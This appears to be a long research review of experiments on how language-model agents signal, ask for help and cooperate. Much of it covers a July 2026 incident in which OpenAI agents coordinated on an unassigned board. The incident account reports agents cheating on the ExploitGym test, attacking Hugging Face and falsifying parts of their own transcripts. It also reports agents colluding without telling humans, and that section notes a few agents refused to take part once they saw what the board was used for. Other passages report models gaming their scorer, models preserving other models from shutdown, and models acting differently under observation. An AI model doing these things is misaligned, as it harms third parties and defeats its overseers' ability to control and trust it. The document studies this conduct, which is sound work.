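An agent determined to get the right answer still had a reason to look again, since it lacked half of the calculation and could take up to 20 steps. So these results are poor evidence of a robust drive to finish the task, let alone to find a partner. With private stores and the instruction, GPT-6 Astra agents did keep listing and reading, and they used more store operations than agents with a shared store (an average of 6.2 against 5.0 in one version and 8.5 against 5.3 in the other). This resembles the chimpanzees' persistence when the banana didn't arrive, but the agents were also following an instruction to check.

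### Notes that another agent happens to read

Stigmergy is coordination through traces in a shared medium. Biologists first described it in termites, which respond to the parts of a nest that other termites have already built. A termite doesn't need to send a message or know that the others exist. Abrahamsson and colleagues count an agent reading another agent's entry as a minimal case of stigmergy.

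An entry in the store differs from a symbol in a signalling game because the agent that writes it may need the number later. The agent therefore has a reason to write it even if no other agent ever reads it. Similarly, an owl can find a mouse by the sound of it rustling through dry leaves, but the mouse isn't moving in order to be heard.

Some reads were accidental. In the run described above, agent 1 saved its answer, 52, under "eighth_term", and agent 3 then overwrote it with 77, the answer to a different problem. When agent 1 read the entry back, it noted that 77 was wrong and submitted 52. This still counted as one agent reading another's value.

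Such collisions can make up most of an apparent effect. When the second researcher wrote new prompts for the experiment, GPT-5 nano agents read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs, yet none of them listed the store. In 61 of their 76 reads, the agent reused a name of its own, often a generic one such as "calc", and found that another agent had overwritten its value. No pair got the right answer. Only 2 runs remained after the researchers excluded reads of names that the reader had already used.

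Abrahamsson and colleagues say that the experiment does not establish that the agents intended to coordinate. GPT-6 Astra agents with half of the calculation wrote to the store in 50 of 50 runs, whether it was shared or private. Without the instruction to check again, they wrote in 28 and 23 runs with a shared store and in 27 and 20 with private ones. The agents wrote about as often to private stores as to shared ones, which is how an agent keeping its own notes would behave.

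That comparison is weaker evidence against an intention than it may seem, because the prompts were identical and no agent could tell which kind of store it had. An agent that intended to signal to another would probably have behaved the same way with either kind. Abrahamsson and colleagues accept that the equal rates don't show whether any agent considered signalling to another.

The agents' written reasoning gives further grounds for doubt. Of the 381 agents in interdependent pairs that read another agent's entry, 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process, and none of these was a GPT-6 Astra agent. Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing anything another agent had written, so those mentions probably came from the wording of the task. Written reasoning can leave out real causes, but an agent could have read the entry simply because the task names C_A, the agent lacks C_A, and the store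 contains an entry called C_A.

Abrahamsson and colleagues apply the philosopher Luciano Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" to this behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued their own tasks through a medium they didn't know they shared. On that reading, each agent's goal is to answer correctly and doesn't involve a partner. Imitation and optimisation can also explain the notes, since programmers often save intermediate results and training may have rewarded models for doing the same.

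Abrahamsson and colleagues point out that researchers would have to vary what the writer knows about its readers to find out whether agents ever write in order to be read. They could tell some agents that the store is private, others that a colleague who needs C_B can read it, and others that a colleague who already has C_B can read it. An agent that writes for its reader should save the value most reliably when the colleague needs it, and perhaps add a label the colleague would understand. An agent keeping notes for itself should write the same thing in all three cases.

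Such a test should pay particular attention to names, because the agents in the original experiment seldom had to work out what a partner would call something. Of their 615 reads of another agent's entry, 396 used names that the task supplied. The agents were also all copies of one language model, and such copies share many conventions from the start, so they can coordinate without reasoning about what a partner will understand. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a finding by Hayler and colleagues that leading language models coordinate well with their own copies and poorly with other models. Agents that learn their own signals can have the opposite difficulty, as in the experiments where agents that succeeded with their partners failed with exact copies of themselves.

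### When agents ask each other for help

Two teams have reproduced parts of an episode from July 2026 in which many of OpenAI's agents organised themselves by messaging each other. The teams' experiments are relevant to when an agent asks for help.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 at a time. Half of them couldn't finish their task because, according to a note in their workspace, their decryption key had gone to a different agent by mistake. A configuration file listed a message board that nobody had assigned to the agents. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted a request for it, the first of them 62 seconds after the run began, and all 35 read other agents' posts. When the file listed a read-only service instead of the board, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

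None of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so nobody answered the requests. The requests came from agents that had something to gain by asking, as one would expect if asking was a means to finishing the task. The note also told these agents that someone else had their key, which may be part of why they asked. The key holders never saw a request, so their silence doesn't show that they were unwilling to help.

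*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) studied one agent at a time and simulated the others with a program. The agent had to analyse a file describing a protein's structure, but the file was missing. While it worked, the program added files that seemed to come from other agents, some of which appeared to be using similar protein files. Across the models tested, few agents asked the simulated agents for help.

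Slocum and colleagues then added a line to the prompt stating that the agent had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents when this was helpful. Requests became much more common. They consider this crude evidence that real training in collaboration could increase coordination, but the added line didn't train anything. It also didn't make a request any more likely to succeed. The line described the agent as a collaborator, and the agent behaved more like one, which is what the imitation account predicts. (It might also have taken the line as a hint that asking was allowed.)

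The same request can also serve different goals. In some runs, which Slocum and colleagues excluded from their results, agents read the code that scored them and inferred that asking for help would raise their score. Such an agent might write exactly the same request as one that needed the file, without expecting anyone to send it.

### Who listens and who benefits

Other experiments from 2026 change what a message does for the partner, or who can read it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) instructs agents to maximise their group's total revenue, and each agent needs information that others hold. Sending information doesn't change the sender's own payoff, so an agent that pursued the stated goal competently would always send it. Some agents withheld it or delayed sending it, which shows that giving an agent a goal in plain English doesn't guarantee that it will pursue that goal. The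 behaviour doesn't show that the agents were pursuing a selfish goal instead, since withholding information earned them nothing.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), the effect of communication on cooperation depended on who could read the messages. In groups without a manager, agents cooperated on average 59 per cent of the time when they couldn't communicate, 70 per cent when they could only send private messages, and 92 per cent when they could communicate publicly. Google's Gemini cooperated 55.5 per cent of the time without communication but only 31.5 per cent with private messages. The paper's explanation is that private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, while public messages create norms that agents then follow.

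Sensitivity to an audience was one of the field markers of intentional signalling in animals, but it is weaker evidence in a language model. People write differently when others are watching, and a model trained on their writing can learn this pattern. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), models wrote more when the prompt described an audience and used a more varied vocabulary when the prompt said that someone was monitoring them, though neither change has an obvious use.

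*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares an agent's public statements in a debate with its off-the-record statements, keeping everything else the same. In social settings that pressured the agent to agree, it often moved publicly towards the position of a participant who mattered to it. Off the record, it frequently mentioned weighing that relationship, although nobody had given it the goal of staying on good terms. This looks more like a means to an end than a change in style does. However, tactful junior employees behave the same way in many stories and office emails, so the agent may be imitating such text.

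Experiments with language-model agents need a further control that human studies seldom require. A language model may respond to almost any text in its prompt, so a message can affect it without communicating anything. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) describes a design in which agents in some groups send each other ten numbers every round, while agents in other groups receive random numbers generated by a program. If both kinds of number changed behaviour equally, the effect would come from seeing numbers rather than from any information a partner had sent.

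### Helping as a means and helping for its own sake

An agent might help another because doing so serves its own goal or because it values the other's success in itself. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, call the first kind of cooperation instrumental and the second terminal. The two can look identical until the agents' interests diverge. If a copy's reward is opposed to the agent's own, an agent that helps out of terminal concern should keep helping, while one that helps because copies usually share its goals should stop.

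Perrault and Wilder propose inferring agents' motives from their choices, without relying on what the agents write about their motives. They assume that an agent's choice reflects what it gains directly, what it gains through cooperation, and any terminal value it places on the other's welfare. They describe four ways to separate these three factors, each of which depends on an assumption.

| What the researcher changes | What the researcher must assume | What follows |
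|---|---|---|
| Whether helping can pay off later, for example through reputation | Only the instrumental value of helping changes | If behaviour changes, some of the help is instrumental |
| What the agent can give, for example a pleasant task in place of money | The gift is of little use to the giver in a single encounter | If the agent still gives, terminal concern is more likely |
| The description of the partner, leaving the instrumental value of helping the same | The two descriptions really are equivalent in this respect | If behaviour changes, terminal concern plays a part; if not, nothing follows |
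| The description of the partner, changing the instrumental value of helping | A change in terminal concern doesn't exactly cancel the effect | If behaviour doesn't change, this is evidence against an instrumental motive; if it does, the cause is unclear |

These designs were tested in a fictional environment where language models earn credits by doing tasks. At the end of every round, each model pays 10 credits for its upkeep, and any model whose balance falls below zero is permanently shut down. The prompt also allows models to spend credits on whatever goals they prefer.

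In one choice, the model has 9 credits and the other model has 20. If the model takes a task worth 1 credit, it ends the round with 9 + 1 − 10 = 0 credits and survives. If it takes nothing, the other model receives 10,000 credits, but the first model's balance falls to −1 and it is shut down. The other model survives either way. In a second choice, the other model is at risk, and the first can either take 100 credits and let it shut down or take nothing and save it. A third choice measures how many credits for itself the model values as much as 40 for the other.

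In the fourth choice, the model could give tasks to another model. GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, tended to choose labelling data over tutoring even when this earned it fewer credits, so Perrault and Wilder asked whether it would give up some labelling so that the other model could have more. Both models earned the same credits whatever it chose.

The prompt described the other model as anything from an exact copy to a stranger with different weights, and sometimes added a detail, such as that it had similar goals or spent its spare credits on video games. The prompt called an exact copy either the model's "continuation" or a "fork", and the two descriptions were otherwise essentially the same.

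### How three models chose

GPT 5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for other models less. But it usually accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a continuation, and almost never did so for a fork. It also gave up its preferred tasks most often for a continuation, in about half of cases. Since a fork would be just as useful to it as a continuation, Perrault and Wilder conclude that its choices partly reflect terminal concern, meaning concern for another model for that model's own sake, and that this concern depends on how close to itself the other model seems.

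When the prompt said that future partners would see its decision, GPT 5.6 Sol gave other models more credits and more of the tasks it preferred. This suggests that reputation influences some of its choices. However, it didn't become more willing to be shut down or less willing to let other models be shut down.

A different prompt described the exercise as a simulated evaluation used in training, in which a model's reward was the credits it accumulated, averaged over many runs. Under this prompt, GPT 5.6 Sol became much less cooperative in nearly every respect and mostly maximised its own immediate credits, although a model in such a setting could do well by cooperating with copies whose choices it can predict.

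The open-weight model GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It was sometimes reluctant to let any partner shut down, about as often in private as in public, which suggests a motive other than reputation. It also gave unfamiliar models more credits and more of the preferred tasks when its choices were public, and it cooperated less in the evaluation setting.

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, was generous to nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown so that another model could receive 10,000 credits, refused to let others shut down for its own gain, and nearly always took worse tasks to improve theirs. The main exception was the partner that played video games, which it was more willing to let shut down. Publicity made little difference, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its cooperation to non-instrumental motives. (It refused to answer 43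 of 48 times when asked, in public, whether to shut down for the benefit of its continuation, so little is known about that case.)

In the evaluation setting, Claude Fable 5.1 began to favour its copies. It also became more willing to let a copy, or a model with similar goals, shut down in return for credits. This makes sense if it was trying to raise the total earned by all models that would make the same choice. The other two models showed no sign of this reasoning.

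### What a change of wording shows

The contrast between "continuation" and "fork" is the neatest result and the hardest to interpret. If GPT 5.6 Sol treats its continuation as itself, accepting shutdown to benefit it is closer to self-interest than to concern for another. Perrault and Wilder recognise that AI agents may not draw a firm line between themselves and others, but that possibility makes "other-regarding" an awkward name for the motive.

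Imitation explains the contrast just as well. In human writing, a person's continuation is the same person later on, while a fork is a separate branch. A model that follows these associations would sacrifice itself for a continuation but not for a fork, even if it placed no stable value on either. The design can rule out usefulness as the explanation, because both copies are equally useful, but it can't distinguish a preference from a reaction to a word. Testing several paraphrases would help, because a model with a real preference should treat an exact copy the same way whether the prompt calls it a "continuation", a "later instance" or "the process that resumes from this point".

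Giving tasks as gifts has its own problem, because it assumes that the other model likes the same tasks as the giver. That is reasonable if the other model is a copy, but it is doubtful for a stranger, so a considerate agent might well decline to give a stranger tasks that the stranger may not enjoy.

Perrault and Wilder found that changing the framing, or the role the prompt suggested, could alter the models' behaviour dramatically, so they don't expect the findings to predict much in other settings. They present the experiment mainly as a method for testing future models, which they think will have more durable dispositions because developers have reasons to train for them. If a current model helps its copies under one description and ignores them under another, it probably has no settled goal of helping them, though it may pursue the goal that each prompt suggests.

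The models' stated reasons only partly matched their choices. Perrault and Wilder checked whether responses mentioned reputation when choices were public. They could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning, and most of its increase in cooperation came from responses that mentioned reputation. They could read only summaries of GPT 5.6 Sol's reasoning, and some of the changes in its behaviour barely appeared in them.

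*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, raises the same problem. The researchers gave seven leading models tasks whose completion would lead to another AI model being shut down. The models acted to preserve the other model, although nobody had asked them to or offered them anything for doing so. They did this much less often when their earlier dealings with the other model had all been hostile, but they didn't stop altogether. The lack of a reward counts against a simple instrumental motive. However, stories in which machines protect one another are common in human writing, and the researchers define the behaviour purely by its outcome and claim no social motive behind it.

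Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GLM 5.3 mentioned an evaluation or simulation in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses, and in 46 per cent when the prompt said it was in one. GPT 5.6 Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses. Perrault and Wilder treat these rates as minimums, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A model that suspects its generosity is being tested can act generously to pass. The suspicion would be correct here, because the credits were fictional and no other model would receive them.

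## An observed case of agents organising themselves by messages in July 2026

The experiments with missing keys and missing files imitate something OpenAI's own agents did in July 2026 without anyone planning it. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a system can break into software through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave text for each other, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They collaborated to cheat on the test, which led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

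The fullest account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day.

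### From a request for help to a division of work

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The main message board began with an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841. It had discovered that it could create entries in a shared store of software packages, and it spent some hours testing what else this allowed. It then concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way. It had already noticed other agents using the same store, and it reasoned that "other agents may solve same or related tasks". It left an entry in which it named the task and the obstacle and asked for help finding an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

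Most of the discussion was about tasks that agents were stuck on. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those 198 are 22 per cent of the test but made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. This is probably partly because stuck agents needed help, but an agent with an unsolvable task also runs for longer, which gives it more time to find a message board.

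The agents gave themselves names, often taken from their tasks, and their requests often ended with the label to put on the answer. METR counted about 19,000 questions and requests, and about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas. The agents also developed rules for shared work, using words such as HOLD, STOP, VETO and "owner". In one team, agent B was responsible for a shared file, which disappeared while B wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write the file. D followed an earlier precedent, announced a countdown, and restored the file after no one vetoed it. When B came back, it thanked D.

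The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that its peers were ignoring its requests to pause.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, either directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent.

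### Agents that risked their own task

An agent's run normally ends when it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns from being scored. A departing agent could use the board to leave that information for the others, at the risk of spoiling its own submission. The agent that first proposed such experiments later cancelled its own. It estimated that the experiment could help only in a case with a probability below 5 per cent, and that the risk might be above 20 per cent.

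Others went ahead. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in a summary that shares the report's title, calls the recruits "sacrificial" agents. Many of them thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off. A third agent argued that it should keep its word because it had no score left to lose and the result would save hundreds. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against wasting its budget but that fairness favoured going ahead. METR couldn't confirm whether it ran the experiment.

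### How reliable the record is

These stories come from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study them, and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. The copies made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. METR warns that the chosen stories may therefore make the agents look kinder or better coordinated than they were. It also can't rule out that the copies misled it deliberately, since the same model had taken part in the incident.

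The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them, and estimate that their record covers a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts in at least 7 per cent of cases, but the falsifications that the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, could redact the report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they know of no important omissions other than those they mark. Some critics still reject the word "independent" because continued access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

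The lack of any comparison matters more for the question of agency than the gaps do. Nobody ran the same agents with a board that no one else could read, or with peers whose success was irrelevant to them. The investigators couldn't run these comparisons afterwards because OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

### Whether the messages meet the criteria for intentional signals

In the experiment with a scratch store, an entry could have been a note the writer kept for itself. That explanation doesn't work for a request for help, which is useless unless someone else reads it.

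The agents also adjusted to their listeners, which is one of the criteria biologists use for animals. Recruiters urged agents to take risks if those agents believed they had been disqualified. When an agent that hadn't been disqualified asked about trying a new method, the agent that had developed it advised against this, because the asking agent had more to lose from a failure. One agent set up a mailbox for itself because the main list had become too long. It then tried to leave a message in a colleague's mailbox, but found that the colleague didn't have one, so it posted to the main list as before.

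Some agents used messages to try to correct what others believed. Several set off false alarms by accident, then posted apologies explaining that the alarms meant nothing. Trying to correct a listener's beliefs goes beyond getting it to do something, and is closer to Grice's account than anything the trained signallers did.

The agents also persisted while varying their methods. They tried several approaches to the same problem and recruited new volunteers when a round of experiments failed. After one volunteer stopped responding, other agents told everyone not to repeat its test.

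But imitation of human writing could produce all of this. A mistake the agents made is better evidence. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. But they had read in the ExploitGym paper that a scorer would also check how they got the answer, so they kept looking for a way round a check that OpenAI didn't use. OpenAI points out that this extra work did nothing for their scores.

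If the agents had simply been disposed to submit any correct answer, they would have finished early. Instead, they acted on an expectation about what would follow from submitting, which they had formed during the run from something they read. Heyes and Dickinson set a similar requirement for a rat, that its action depend on its knowledge of the outcome, though here the supposed knowledge was false. Someone who thinks the agents were merely optimising can reply that training had rewarded them for worrying about scorers. That may explain why they looked for a hidden check, but the particular check they tried to get round came from the paper.

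### Why they helped each other

The simplest explanation for the cooperation is that each agent was trying to raise its own score. METR had its assistants classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could give more than one reason: 97 gave getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 gave getting solutions or records of other attempts, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 gave helping peers or the group. The investigators didn't check the classifications carefully, and agents may not state their real reasons. Still, a general way to cheat would have benefited every agent that helped find it, so self-interest could explain much of the cooperation.

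It doesn't easily explain help from agents whose runs were about to end. An agent that believes it is already disqualified has little to lose by making a sacrifice, but that belief gives it no reason to make one. Repayment isn't a good explanation either, because explicit trades were rare and an agent can't be repaid after its run ends. The investigators also didn't notice any agents taking from the board while steering others towards their own tasks. Some agents had mixed motives within a single thought. An agent quoted by OpenAI considered helping a peer, observed that "our task doesn't benefit", and added that the collective might find a general route if someone had more time.

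Training could have produced self-sacrifice without any concern for others. Suppose an agent lowers its own chance of passing its task by p, which raises the chance of each of n other agents by d. If training scores each agent only on its own answer, the agent loses p and gains nothing. If every agent receives the group's total score, the expected change in that score is nd − p. With p = 0.1, n = 200 and d = 0.001, the gain is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so training on a shared score would reinforce the sacrifice.

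*Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agents carried over a willingness to sacrifice reward from cooperative training. A commenter objected that companies usually reward a model for its own answer. OpenAI does train some agents to work together on a task, and believes that the unauthorised messaging began as a generalisation from this training. That hypothesis does not explain the sacrifices. The investigators' remit did not include how training produced the behaviour, and OpenAI redacted part of their description of how it trained the research model.

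*Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, gives a different explanation, taken from an interview with the AI researcher David Krueger. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does, so it should compare the outcomes if both cooperate and if both refuse. This fits the absence of free-riding but fits the sacrifices less well, because an agent asked to give up its run is no longer in the same position as the copies that will benefit. It could reason that all copies do better if each accepts when its turn comes, but the reasoning that METR published refers to "peers" and a "collective" and does not contain this argument.

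Being copies probably helped the agents understand each other. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests that they shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models. Shared context makes coordination easier but doesn't give the agents a motive to coordinate.

Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* calls the behaviour "eerily human". One would expect this if the agents were imitating human teams, since owners, deadlines, vetoes and appeals to a promise are common in writing about work. *Liquid intelligence* argues against the related idea that the agents had absorbed human values, noting that they cooperated with one another but not with the people running the company. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also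 stresses that none of the agents informed a human. The investigators found between three and six agents in the transcripts that considered doing so. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report anything.

That silence is evidence against the idea that the agents cared about everyone affected. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they were imitating people, since human colleagues often cover for each other. It doesn't establish that they were loyal to the group, because they had no obvious way to report. A few agents refused to take part when they saw what the board was being used for. Others seem to have accepted goals from whoever posted them. One paused because an action was unauthorised, then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

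Self-interest is probably enough to explain why most agents joined. Imitation and training in teamwork are at least as plausible explanations for the late sacrifices as concern for the group. The incident includes no comparison like those Perrault and Wilder used to separate such motives.

### One run, one model or one group

So far "agent" has meant a single run, with its own task, budget and memory. This definition helps explain why one agent cancelled an experiment and another went ahead, or why one asked permission to email a stranger and another vetoed it. But the boundary of a run isn't always clear. Technical resets sometimes returned an agent to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board, and one agent found messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. When PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to an agent with the same task, it was helping a competitor if its goal was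 a high score for its own run, but continuing its work through another agent if its goal was to get the task solved.

One could instead treat the model as the agent, since nearly all the runs used the same weights. OpenAI had cleared an earlier message board when it rebuilt the package store in early July, and within days new runs had created another. Nothing on the old board could have caused this, so the tendency to communicate must have come from the model or from the situation OpenAI placed it in. However, the model had no single plan, as its runs argued, refused each other's requests and undid each other's work.

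The group also has some claim to agency. METR thinks the group achieved results that even a very long-lived single agent probably couldn't have, and the group's projects outlasted the runs that started them. Hundreds of agents changed direction within hours when a new opportunity appeared, but each could have switched for its own reasons, without the group having a goal. Early on 12 July, many runs stopped at once, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. If other agents had taken over the vacant roles and resumed the same plans, the case for a group agent would be stronger. The drop in activity isn't clear evidence against a group agent, because far fewer agents were left and the attack had produced little they could use.
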